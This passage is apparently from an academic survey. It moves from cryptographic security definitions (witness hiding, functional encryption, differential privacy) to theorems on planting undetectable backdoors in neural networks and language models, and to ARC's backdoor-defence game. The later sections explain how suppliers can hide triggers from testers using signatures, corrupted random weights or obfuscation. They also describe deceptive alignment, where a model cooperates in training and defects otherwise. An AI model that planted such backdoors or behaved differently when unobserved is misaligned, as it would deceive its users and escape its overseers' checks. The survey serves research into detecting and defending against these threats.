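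The weaker definition also helped recover part of the stronger one. Feige and Shamir built five-message zero-knowledge arguments for every problem in NP, assuming only one-way functions. An argument is a proof reliable only against cheating provers with limited computing power. The verifier first sets up a commitment scheme with a trapdoor that allows its holder to open a commitment as either 0 or 1. It then uses a witness-hiding protocol to prove it knows the trapdoor. The prover can't learn the trapdoor from this, so it can safely use the scheme in its own proof.

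Witness hiding protects only complete witnesses. Some information about them may leak, and Feige and Shamir left open whether individual bits stay hidden. The verifier may also learn to perform a new computation, or keep the transcript as evidence that the conversation took place, both of which zero knowledge rules out. Such evidence is useful for signatures, because a signature that anyone could simulate would be useless.

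### Functional encryption

In *Functional Encryption* (2011), Boneh, Sahai and Waters defined the security of functional encryption with a simulator. The simulator has to reproduce what the adversary learns from an encrypted message m, given only f(m) for each key the adversary holds, where f is that key's function. They proved that no scheme meets this definition, even for identity-based encryption, in which a key for a name opens only messages addressed to that name.

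The difficulty arises when the adversary requests a key after seeing the ciphertexts. Suppose keys are 1,000 bits long and the adversary receives encryptions of 1,128 random bits, all addressed to Alice. The simulator must produce the ciphertexts without knowing these bits. When the adversary requests Alice's key, the simulator learns the bits and must supply a key that decrypts the ciphertexts to them. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys, so the ciphertexts can decrypt to at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2¹¹²⁸ possible messages. The simulator therefore succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

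A simulator could avoid this by learning Alice's bits before creating the ciphertexts. To prevent that, the adversary hashes the ciphertexts and requests a key for the hash, as if it were a name, before requesting Alice's key. The judge can check the order of the requests to confirm that the ciphertexts existed before the simulator learned the bits.

The proof models the hash as a random oracle that the simulator can query but not control. If the simulator may choose the oracle's answers, simulation security becomes possible for identity-based encryption. To send Alice a message m, the sender encrypts a random string r for her and attaches H(r) ⊕ m, where H is the oracle. The simulator attaches a random string R instead, and when it later learns m, it sets H(r) to R ⊕ m. Nobody can change the outputs of a real hash function this way, so the guarantee is subject to the usual doubts about random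 oracles.

*Functional Encryption: New Perspectives and Lower Bounds* (Agrawal, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2012) identified an obstacle to simulation-based security that remains even if the adversary requests all its keys before seeing the ciphertext. The encrypted message is the key of a pseudorandom function, and each decryption key reveals one bit of the function's output. The simulator receives these bits and must create a ciphertext that decrypts to them under keys it has already issued. With a million decryption keys, a ciphertext of half a million bits would be a compressed version of a million random-looking bits, and no efficient method can compress such a string. Limiting the number of keys in advance avoids this problem. With such a limit, *Functional Encryption with Bounded Collusions via Multi-Party Computation* (Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wee) constructed functional encryption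 for all efficiently computable functions.

The weaker definition adapts the indistinguishability game for ordinary encryption, in which an attacker guesses which of two messages was encrypted. Here the attacker also holds decryption keys, but each key must give the same result on both messages. Otherwise, the attacker could identify the message by decrypting the ciphertext and comparing results.

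Boneh and colleagues gave an example of a scheme that meets this definition but reveals the message. Let π be a one-way permutation, a one-way function that never gives the same output for two different inputs. Suppose everyone is allowed to learn π(m) but nothing more about m. Publishing π(m) as the ciphertext would be sensible, since nobody can efficiently recover a random m from it. But publishing m itself also meets the definition. The attacker has to choose messages with π(m₀) = π(m₁), so m₀ and m₁ must be the same message and their ciphertexts are identical.

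Witness indistinguishability guarantees nothing for the same reason when there is only one witness, and neither does iO when each function has only one allowed program. In functional encryption, the indistinguishability definition doesn't protect any secrecy that depends on f(m) being hard to invert. It works much better for access control, where a key reveals either the whole message or nothing about it. For such schemes that don't hide the access rule, Boneh and colleagues showed how to turn indistinguishability security into simulation security in the random oracle model. In *On the Power of Rewinding Simulators in Functional Encryption*, De Caro and Iovino later described the search for a definition without either weakness as still open.

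### Statistical databases

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without that access. This requirement resembles semantic security for encryption. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006) presented a proof, developed with Moni Naor, that no useful database can meet the requirement in general.

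Her example treats a person's exact height as sensitive. A database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and an adversary knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The adversary can work out Gross's height from the database, while someone who knows only the comparison learns relatively little. The attack works even if Gross is not in the database.

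The general proof replaces the comparison with a masked secret. Let w be the database's answers, which are hard to guess in advance, and let y be a secret about someone. The auxiliary input is y ⊕ r, where r is a random-looking string computed from w. Anyone with access to the database can find w, compute r and recover y, but y ⊕ r looks random to everyone else. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent this as long as they stay roughly correct. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) uses error-correcting codes to obtain the same r from slightly different answers.

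Dwork and Naor wrote that "the obstacle is usefulness itself," since a database that returned only random noise would be safe. Encryption avoids this problem because a ciphertext has to be useful only to the recipient, who has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas no key separates a database's honest users from its adversaries. Dwork and Naor called the resemblance to obfuscation intriguing but superficial. It has looked closer since the 2014 attack on VBB obfuscation, in which the auxiliary input also contains a secret that only someone with the obfuscated program can unlock.

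Differential privacy replaces Dalenius's absolute guarantee with a relative one. Let K be the randomised method that answers questions about the data. K is ε-differentially private if, for all databases D₁ and D₂ that differ by one person's record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

One person's decision to take part therefore changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross, including her record has little effect on her chance of being covered.

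Suppose a hospital database contains 1,000 people with diabetes, and ε = 0.1. Adding or removing one person changes this count by at most 1. The database adds random noise z to the count, with probability density proportional to e^(−|z|/10), where 10 is 1/ε. The error averages 10 and exceeds 50 less than 1% of the time, so an analyst still gets a useful estimate. Removing Terry Gross might lower the true count to 999, but this changes the probability density of any reported answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, so the analyst can hardly tell whether she was included.

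The guarantee weakens predictably with repeated use, because the factors for separate answers multiply. Ten answers with ε = 0.1 together satisfy the definition with ε = 1, a factor of about 2.7. This property, called composition, holds even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. To keep the total at 0.1, the database would have to add ten times as much noise to each answer, with an average error of 100. Some sets of questions need less noise. In a table of patients by age group, for example, each person affects only one count, so the whole table needs no more noise per entry than a single count.

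The guarantee also holds whatever else the adversary knows, because the inequality concerns only how the database chooses its answers. But in Dwork's example, an adversary with the right side information can still work out Terry Gross's height from a good estimate of the average. Differential privacy ensures only that her own record makes little difference to how likely this is. Large groups get little protection either. For 100 people and ε = 0.1, the factor can reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Dwork accepted this because a statistical database is supposed to reveal facts about large groups.

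### Four questions for a weakened definition

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any weaker definition:

- Can anyone meet it? One-message proofs can be witness indistinguishable even for problems where they cannot be zero-knowledge.
- Where is it empty? A scheme can satisfy the indistinguishability definition for functional encryption and still publish the message.
- Can useful applications be proved from it? Witness indistinguishability needed a second puzzle before it could protect a prover's secret.
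- Does it survive side information and repeated use? Zero knowledge can fail after two parallel runs, whereas differential privacy gives a bound for any number of answers.

The 2020 construction meets the iO definition under well-studied assumptions, provided attackers have no quantum computers, but it is far too slow to use. iO gives no useful protection when every program of the same size and function reveals the secret. With punctured keys and hidden branches, iO is still strong enough to build public-key encryption, signatures and much else. Side information about the two programs being compared doesn't weaken iO, because the definition already lets the adversary know both in full. The guarantee also holds for many obfuscated programs at once, since a proof can replace them one at a time.

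## 2022 to 2026: proofs that backdoors in AI models can be undetectable

Obfuscation protects a program's owner from people who read the code. A dishonest supplier of AI models may want the same protection from customers who want to know whether a model contains anything harmful. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company could build in a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave on special inputs, called triggers, and behave normally on everything else. It could then sell applicants advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to get approved. Testing the model on past applications wouldn't expose the backdoor, because triggers almost never occur in ordinary data.

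Most such models are neural networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and applies a simple function to the results. Training adjusts the weights until the network fits a set of examples. Before 2022, researchers mostly judged a backdoor by whether it got past the known detectors, and they responded to each new detector by finding new ways to evade it. Goldwasser and her co-authors asked whether a backdoor could get past every efficient detector, including those nobody had invented yet.

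### The definitions

The definition starts from an honest training procedure, Train, which takes examples and outputs a model. A backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. The first takes the place of Train and outputs a model together with a secret key. The second uses the key to turn an input into a very similar one on which the model gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if every efficient tester has only a negligible advantage in telling which of the two procedures produced a model. There are two main versions:

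- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for testers that can only query the model.
- It is white-box undetectable if it holds even for testers that see the model's full description, including every weight.

As with encryption and iO, security means that two things look alike, in this case honestly trained models and backdoored ones. The guarantee therefore depends on what an honest supplier would have delivered. If Train, the honest training algorithm, always output the same trivial model, a white-box undetectable backdoor would be impossible, because any other model would be detected.

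Goldwasser and colleagues also defined non-replicability. A backdoor is non-replicable if someone who has seen many inputs along with their triggered versions is no better at producing new triggered inputs than someone who has only the model. The definition has to make this comparison because many networks without backdoors also have adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully chosen changes that make the network misjudge them. Anyone may be able to find these without a key.

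### Backdoors that queries cannot find

If one-way functions exist, every procedure for training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The proof uses digital signatures. The backdoored model gives the same answer as the original model unless part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. A tester could therefore notice a difference only by forging a signature, and producing a new trigger from old ones would also require a forgery. If signatures are 512 bits long, a trigger differs from the original input in at most 513 bits, and the input may have millions.

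Reading the weights doesn't help a tester find an input on which the two models differ, because the model contains only the public key for checking signatures. But the tester may recognise the signature check itself, so this backdoor is not white-box undetectable.

### Backdoors in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors can be white-box undetectable in two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training.

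The first kind uses a method called random Fourier features. An honest supplier draws the hidden weights from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The backdoored network's weights look the same but contain a periodic pattern along a secret direction. Finding the pattern means solving a version of learning with errors that uses real numbers. An efficient solution would let quantum computers efficiently solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

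The second kind of backdoor uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem, the problem of detecting a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the ReLU guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic one, because a tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the neural network grows but need not shrink fast enough to count as negligible.

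In both cases the supplier runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client could demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed the procedure, but the proof would rule out the backdoor only if it also covered the random numbers. Existing detectors that look for statistical traces in the network would also fail unless they could solve the underlying hard problem.

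The results also limit what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose a training method produced only robust networks, meaning networks without adversarial examples. If that method had an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest supplier could deliver a network in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore studied defences that don't require finding the backdoor, such as adding noise to the inputs.

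The key's holder triggers the white-box backdoors by adding the same secret vector to every input. Anyone who sees one input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to find the vector, then use the backdoor on any other input. The signature backdoor avoids this practical weakness.

### What iO adds

Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscating the signature check to hide it from someone who reads the weights, but noted that the iO guarantee is too weak to give white-box undetectability by itself. iO hides the differences only between programs that compute the same function, and the models with and without the check give different answers on signed inputs. Differing-inputs obfuscation would work for these two models, but its general form probably doesn't exist.

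Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues got around this in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) by changing what the honest supplier does. In their "honest obfuscated pipeline", the supplier trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it before release. Obfuscation converts the network into a Boolean circuit, applies iO and converts the result back into a network. If iO and one-way functions exist, every such pipeline has a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

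The two tools from Waters and Sahai's encryption proof, iO and a pseudorandom generator, are enough to show how a hidden branch in a network can go unnoticed. If no input can trigger the branch, it never runs, so iO hides whether the network contains it. The pseudorandom generator can then hide the change from an impossible condition to one that only the key's holder can meet. A tester who sees the obfuscated network's weights therefore does no better than one who can only query it.

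Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise the main objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, which is that the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits too. The theorem guarantees only that a backdoored obfuscated network looks like an honest obfuscated one, not that either looks like an ordinary network, so a client who refuses obfuscated models is unaffected. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have good reasons to obfuscate, since weights can reveal trade secrets and parts of the training data. But general iO is far too slow to run a network this way, and the theorem would not apply if a supplier used a faster, informal kind of obfuscation.

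### Testers with unlimited computing time

The backdoors described so far are safe only from efficient testers. In July 2026, Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa proved a white-box result that holds however long the tester computes. It covers networks with many layers, subject to three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix that training never changes, and compresses n numbers into a smaller number m.
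- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so that inputs to them that are far apart never end up very close together, and nearby inputs never end up very far apart.
- The network's inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values of pixels.

Bogdanov and colleagues compared the honest and backdoored models using total variation distance, the largest advantage any test can have in telling them apart. They proved that this distance is at most of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This part of the theorem needs no unproven assumption.

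The bound is nearly tight, because adding up the squares of all the first-layer weights gives a test with an advantage of order √(m/n). For n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, the expected total is a billion in an honest model and about 1,000 less in a backdoored one. The total varies by about 45,000 from one model to the next, so testing a single model reveals almost nothing. But the advantage isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. With 20,000 models from the same supplier, the shift in the average total would be about three times its random variation.

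This backdoor also has a different effect from the earlier ones. Its key is a vector z, and adding z to any input x leaves the model's output almost unchanged. The key holder can therefore alter an input with almost no effect on the output, but can't choose the output. Whether a similar backdoor could give more control is an open question. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a company shows that it trained the model by revealing z or proving that it knows z.

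### Does the key give any advantage?

A backdoor can be undetectable and still be useless, if people without the key can do the same things. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore defined backdoor strength as a ratio:

strength = (smallest output difference that an efficient adversary without the key can achieve between two distinct inputs) ÷ (largest output difference between any x and x + z).

A strength of 1,000 means the key makes outputs match at least 1,000 times more closely than anyone can manage without it. At a strength of 1 or less, the key guarantees no advantage. If standard lattice problems are hard, the backdoor's strength is at least 2ⁿᐟᵐ / (β√(nm)), up to smaller factors. Here β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With the dimensions above, 2ⁿᐟᵐ is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and √(nm) is only about 2¹⁵.

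They report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features has a strength below one. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had presented it as an advantage that their key needs much smaller changes to an input than natural adversarial examples do. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the key gives its holder less than an outsider can already get, so a client has little reason to fear it. The signature backdoor doesn't have this problem when the original model is robust, because non-replicability then ensures that nobody without the key can find an adversarial example.

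Bogdanov and colleagues also ran two small experiments. In the first, they trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, to turn each picture into a list of numbers that captures what it shows. The outputs for an ankle boot and a version altered with the key were much closer than those for two different ankle boots. The first layer compressed 784 numbers into 256, so √(m/n) was 0.57 and 2ⁿᐟᵐ only about 8. The theorem gives no useful guarantee at that size. The network had to output a list of numbers instead of one of ten categories because a final layer with ten outputs would have compressed the data again, breaking the second constraint.

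The second experiment used a single layer with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30. Outputs matched more than 100 million times as closely with the key as with the best of three search methods. This backdoor is much stronger than the theorem guarantees, but a backdoor this strong is no longer statistically undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss it, but they haven't proved this.

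### Image classifiers in practical use

Two papers from May 2026 concern networks closer to the ones people use. Both cover standard image classifiers, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, considered a supplier who changes some of the weights of an already trained classifier. Nobody knows the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so they compared the backdoored model with a reference they constructed by adding a little random noise to the same weights of the clean classifier. They proved that telling the backdoored model from this reference is at least as hard as sparse PCA. As with the 2022 ReLU networks, the tester's advantage tends to zero but need not be negligible.

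Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such noisy models. Choudhary and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that the noisy model computes the same function as the clean one, so any sound detector must pass it, and must also pass the backdoored model if it can't tell the two noisy models apart. This argument applies to a detector that has to be right about every clean model, but it doesn't rule out a cruder policy of rejecting any classifier whose weights seem to contain added noise. That policy would reject few honest models if honest suppliers don't add noise. The noisy and clean models also compute only approximately the same function in practice, agreeing on between 97.2% and almost 100% of inputs in the experiments.

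Choudhary and colleagues tested three network designs on three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories, the backdoored models assigned triggered images to the attacker's chosen category more than 93% of the time. The lowest average success rate was 61%, for one network on traffic signs. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 at telling backdoored models from the noisy reference, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result covers only those three detectors, while the theorem covers all efficient ones as networks become very large. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by between 0.2 and 9.1 percentage points, and a client who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger drops.

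Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that no practical test can reliably detect their backdoor, provided the client cannot train clean models for comparison. The backdoor strengthens a direction that the network already uses to separate two categories, instead of a random one. A tester can estimate that direction, so the 2022 proof doesn't apply.

In the experiments, the triggers moved images from one category to another 85% to 100% of the time in the backdoored networks. The same triggers also worked on the clean networks, 0% to 96% of the time. For one pair of blood cell types, the backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89%, but for one pair of tissue types, the trigger worked almost as well without the backdoor (96%) as with it (100%).

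### Language models, and the comparison with 2001

The table shows which models each theorem covers and what its guarantee of undetectability depends on.

| Theorem | Models covered | Tester | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | any classifier | efficient, queries only | one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | one hidden layer with random weights | efficient, sees weights | lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
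| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | one hidden layer with random weights | efficient, sees weights | sparse PCA is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | any network that honest suppliers would obfuscate | efficient, sees weights | iO and one-way functions exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | efficient, sees weights | sparse PCA is hard, and the noise rarely changes an answer |
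| Bogdanov and colleagues | random first layer, then layers that roughly preserve distances | unlimited, sees weights | none |

None of the white-box theorems covers a language model trained in the ordinary way, with the weights of every layer adjusted. Kalavasis and colleagues extended their method to language models, but it still requires obfuscating the network. They also had to assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, because a word can't be changed as slightly as a pixel's brightness. According to Eggen and colleagues, Andis Draguns and his co-authors built language models in 2024 with backdoors that no efficient tester can trigger, even with access to the weights. Those backdoors are not fully white-box undetectable, so a tester might still find signs of them.

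A proof that backdoors are undetectable after ordinary training would have to show that backdoored weights look like the weights Train produces. This can be shown for a random first layer because its distribution is known exactly. Eggen and colleagues say that a proof for trained networks would probably need a mathematical description of how their weights are distributed, which is an open problem. No one has proved that a tester can always find a backdoor in an ordinarily trained language model, either.

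Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that some programs reveal their source code however an obfuscator rewrites them. The backdoor theorems show that some backdoored models pass every efficient test, so someone reading the code can't find the backdoor. These results are compatible because each concerns programs designed to produce that outcome, and neither shows that typical programs or models behave the same way.

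The objection that the examples are contrived is weaker for backdoors than it was for unobfuscatable programs in 2001, because a malicious supplier has an incentive to choose the backdoor that is hardest to find, while a software vendor has no reason to write an unobfuscatable program. The supplier is limited mainly by what the client will accept. A client who ordered an ordinarily trained network could reject one that contained an obfuscated circuit or an untrained random layer. The backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues would pass that check because it is inserted into an already trained classifier, but their theorem doesn't cover a client who also rejects weights that seem to contain added noise.

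## 2024 to 2026: weaker questions about a suspect model that can be answered

The undetectability theorems are about a client who examines a model to find out whether it contains a backdoor. A bank may not need to know whether its model has one if it can recognise each triggered loan application on arrival, since it could pass those applications to a human and keep using the model. This task looks easier because the bank already has the input containing the trigger, whereas someone with only the model would first have to find a trigger.

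Christiano, Hilton and colleagues turned this into a precise definition in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley that has also proposed a weaker goal for explaining how neural networks work.

### A game with a random trigger

The definition uses a game about functions that output 0 or 1, such as a model that approves or refuses loans. Both players know the class F of functions the model may come from, such as all networks of a certain design.

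1. The attacker chooses an original function f from F and a distribution D of ordinary inputs.
2. The game draws a trigger x\* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must disagree with f on x\*, but on a random input from D it may disagree with probability at most ε.
4. The game tosses a fair coin. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input x, or f\* with the trigger x\*. It gets the function's full description and can also see the function's answers on random inputs from D.
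5. The defender accepts or rejects the input. It wins if it accepts x or rejects x\*.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, even one who knows the method and has unlimited computing time.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could only guess whether a function was backdoored. The attacker could take two functions that disagree on a single input, use that input as the trigger, and toss a coin to decide which function to call the original. The defender could not tell from the functions which one was backdoored.

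The attacker must also commit to f before seeing x\*, because otherwise it could win by removing a backdoor from f instead of inserting one. Suppose F contains the password checks on 128-bit strings, D is uniform, and the attacker sees x\* first. It can choose an f that accepts only x\* and an f\* that accepts only some other random string. These functions disagree on two of the 2¹²⁸ inputs. Whichever pair the defender receives, it has a check for a random password and an unrelated random input that the check rejects, so it can only guess which pair it was given.

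In the actual order, f is a check for some password w, and x\* is almost certainly a different string. The backdoored f\* must accept x\* and nothing else. The defender can reject any input that the function accepts and will almost always be right.

### When a defender with unlimited time can win

The main theorem depends on how flexible the class F is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules that approve every loan up to some limit have VC dimension 1. Such a rule can approve or refuse any single loan, depending on the limit, but it can't refuse a smaller loan and approve a larger one. Rules that approve every loan between two limits have dimension 2. For a neural network, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according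 to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

Let d be the VC dimension of F. Christiano and colleagues proved that the highest confidence any defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to constant factors. The defender's confidence therefore approaches 1 if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. For d = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, the bounds in the proof put the best possible confidence between 98.5% and 99.95%.

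The limit on the defender comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes 1,000 inputs on which F produces every pattern of answers. It gives 999 of them probability ε each and the last one the remaining probability. It then fixes f's answer on that common input and picks the other 999 answers at random. If the trigger is one of the rare inputs, the attacker changes f's answer only there. The altered pattern of answers is as likely as the original, so the defender can only guess. The trigger is a rare input about 0.1% of the time, and the defender loses half of those games, so it wins at most 99.95% of all games.

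The defence tries to work out what the original function would have answered. The defender draws 20,000 random inputs, records the suspect model's answers, and uses these examples to predict the answer on the input it has to judge. If the model is f\*, each example is wrong with probability at most one in a million, so the chance that any of the 20,000 is wrong is at most 2%. If none is wrong, the defender has learned only from f's answers, even though it never had f.

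A prediction method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth then errs on a new random input with probability at most d/m, where m is one more than the number of examples. Here that bound is about 5%. The defender repeats the procedure many times with fresh examples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the model's own answer.

Voting removes the risk from wrong examples because each round draws new ones. If each round has only a 2% chance of being affected, a quarter of the rounds are extremely unlikely to be. Voting does not remove the prediction errors, because some inputs may be hard to predict in every round. An average error of 5% could mean that a quarter of the predictions are wrong on as many as 20% of triggers, and that half are wrong on as many as 10% of ordinary inputs. The guarantee is therefore only about 85%.

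Christiano and colleagues use more examples in their proof, accepting a greater risk of wrong ones in return for better predictions:

| | 20,000 examples per round | 200,000 examples per round |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a round contains a wrong example | at most 2% | at most 20% |
| Average error when all examples are right | at most 5% | at most 0.5% |
| Guaranteed success after many rounds | about 85% | about 98.5% |

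Using many more examples would ruin the defence. With two million, up to 86% of rounds could contain a wrong one, and the majority might follow the backdoor.

The random trigger matters here too, because the 5% is an average over inputs drawn from D. An attacker who could choose x\* would look for an input on which the predictions usually fail.

ARC describes the defence as distillation plus ensembling, where distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers. When ε is small, the attacker must choose a function that is unusual for its class, and relearning it from examples tends to produce a more typical one. Another defence that works almost as well replaces the suspect function with one drawn at random from F, where a function's probability of being drawn falls exponentially with the number of inputs on which it disagrees with the suspect function.

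### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical defence. Christiano and colleagues call a class of functions efficiently defendable if an efficient defender can reach any desired confidence once ε is below some inverse polynomial. They compare this property with efficient probably approximately correct (PAC) learnability, which means an efficient algorithm can use random examples of any function in the class to find a rule that is almost always right.

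Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can run the same vote with the efficient learning algorithm in place of the slow prediction method. In the proof, the defender needs about 920 rounds for 99% confidence.

The converse is false, at least when functions may query a random oracle. Christiano and colleagues take 2ⁿ functions, each reading its answers from its own part of the oracle. Any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f\* close enough to f, and the defender wins by accepting everything. But nobody can learn these functions from examples, because a function's answers on some inputs don't help predict its answers on others.

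That defender wins only because the attacker has no legal move. A small change to the class gives the attacker one by adding a special input, and the output to give there, to each function's description. The attacker can use this entry to store a backdoor, but the defender can read it and check whether the input matches. The class is still impossible to learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions are enough to build such a class without an oracle.

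### Obfuscation defeats the efficient defender

If iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, which lets the attacker make a key that computes the function everywhere except at one chosen input. Let F(K, x) be such a function with 128-bit inputs and a one-bit output, and let the input distribution D be uniform. The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated program that computes F(K, x).

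Once the attacker knows x\*, it punctures K there. It writes a program that uses the punctured key on every other input and returns a stored bit, the opposite of F(K, x\*), on x\*. The obfuscated version of this program is f\*, which disagrees with f on one input out of 2¹²⁸. Three small changes turn the defender's view of an honest game into its view of a backdoored one:

- Replace the random input x with x\*. The game draws both in the same way, and f doesn't depend on either, so nothing changes.
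- Replace f with an obfuscated program that has the punctured key and stores the correct bit for x\*. The two programs compute the same function, so iO hides the change after padding.
- Flip the stored bit. To anyone who has only the punctured key, F(K, x\*) looks like a coin toss, so no efficient defender can tell the right bit from the wrong one.

An efficient defender therefore does only negligibly better than guessing, even though it has all the information it needs to win. With unlimited time, a defender would almost always win the same game. A class needs at least 2ᵈ functions to produce every pattern on d inputs, so circuits with million-bit descriptions have a VC dimension of at most a million. With ε = 2⁻¹²⁸, the voting defence would then fail with probability below 10⁻³⁰.

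The theorem shares a limitation with the iO-based backdoors of Kalavasis and colleagues, since the honest model is also an obfuscated program. The game permits this because the attacker chooses f. The theorem rules out a defence that works for every circuit, but narrower classes of circuits may still be defendable.

### Looking at how the answer came about

Decision trees are one such class. A decision tree is a flow chart that tests one input bit at a time and ends in a leaf marked 0 or 1. Christiano and colleagues found a defence for trees that needs no examples or learning, provided that ordinary inputs are uniformly random. The defender runs the tree on the suspect input, counts how many different bits it tests, and rejects the input if the number is too large.

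For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the defender wants 99% confidence, and ε is below 10⁻¹⁰. It should reject any input whose path tests 17 or more bits:

- A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 17 with probability 2⁻¹⁷. With at most 1,000 leaves, an ordinary input reaches any leaf that deep less than 1% of the time, so the defender rarely rejects one by mistake.
- The trigger is also a random input as far as f is concerned, so its path in f almost always tests at most 16 bits. Suppose its path in f\* tests k bits. At least a fraction 2⁻⁽¹⁶⁺ᵏ⁾ of all inputs match the trigger on every bit that either path tests. The two trees disagree on all of these inputs, just as they do on the trigger. This fraction must therefore be below 10⁻¹⁰, which requires k to be at least 18. The defender will reject the trigger.

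Decision trees are easier to defend than to learn. The check takes about as long as running the tree once, while Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from random examples alone. Efficient algorithms exist if the learner can choose its own inputs, as a defender who has the tree can. But these algorithms generally need at least as many examples as the input has bits.

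Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits how the function computes its answer, as the depth check does. They found that such defences would be harder to design for Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with AND, OR and NOT. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats one natural approach, which is to watch each gate and raise an alarm when it receives an unusual combination of values. His formula agrees with the simple formula "xₙ and xₙ₋₁" on every input except the trigger, 11…10. On random inputs, each of its gates receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so the trigger doesn't produce an unusual combination at any gate. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active, so a defence might have to simplify the formula before watching it.

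The paper left open whether formulas are efficiently defendable. If they are, they would be a natural example of the gap between defending and learning, because under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm can learn them.

### The comparison with deceptive alignment

ARC is interested in backdoors because of a concern about AI systems that nobody has tampered with. Such a system might learn to cooperate when there are signs that it is in training and to behave uncooperatively when those signs are missing, which is called deceptive alignment. In ARC's analogy, the training process takes the place of the attacker, f is a model that always cooperates, f\* is the deceptive model, and x\* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

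One part of the analogy favours the defender. If the deceptive model misbehaved often on training inputs, training would correct it. The Alignment Research Center therefore argues that ε should be small compared with 1/d, assuming training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The voting defence would then work in the formal game.

But ARC doesn't expect that defence to work on a deceptive model, because the trigger depends on the model's reasoning about whether it is in training, so it isn't random. The voting defence also trains new models on the suspect model's answers, and a similar training process produced the deception. If the new models acquired the same behaviour, they would vote for the deceptive answer. Other methods of finding a more "normal" function have a similar problem, because deceptive strategies may be general enough for those methods to favour them.

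This objection seems decisive against using the theorem as reassurance, because the proof requires a trigger that is random with respect to the original function, and ordinary training does not guarantee that.

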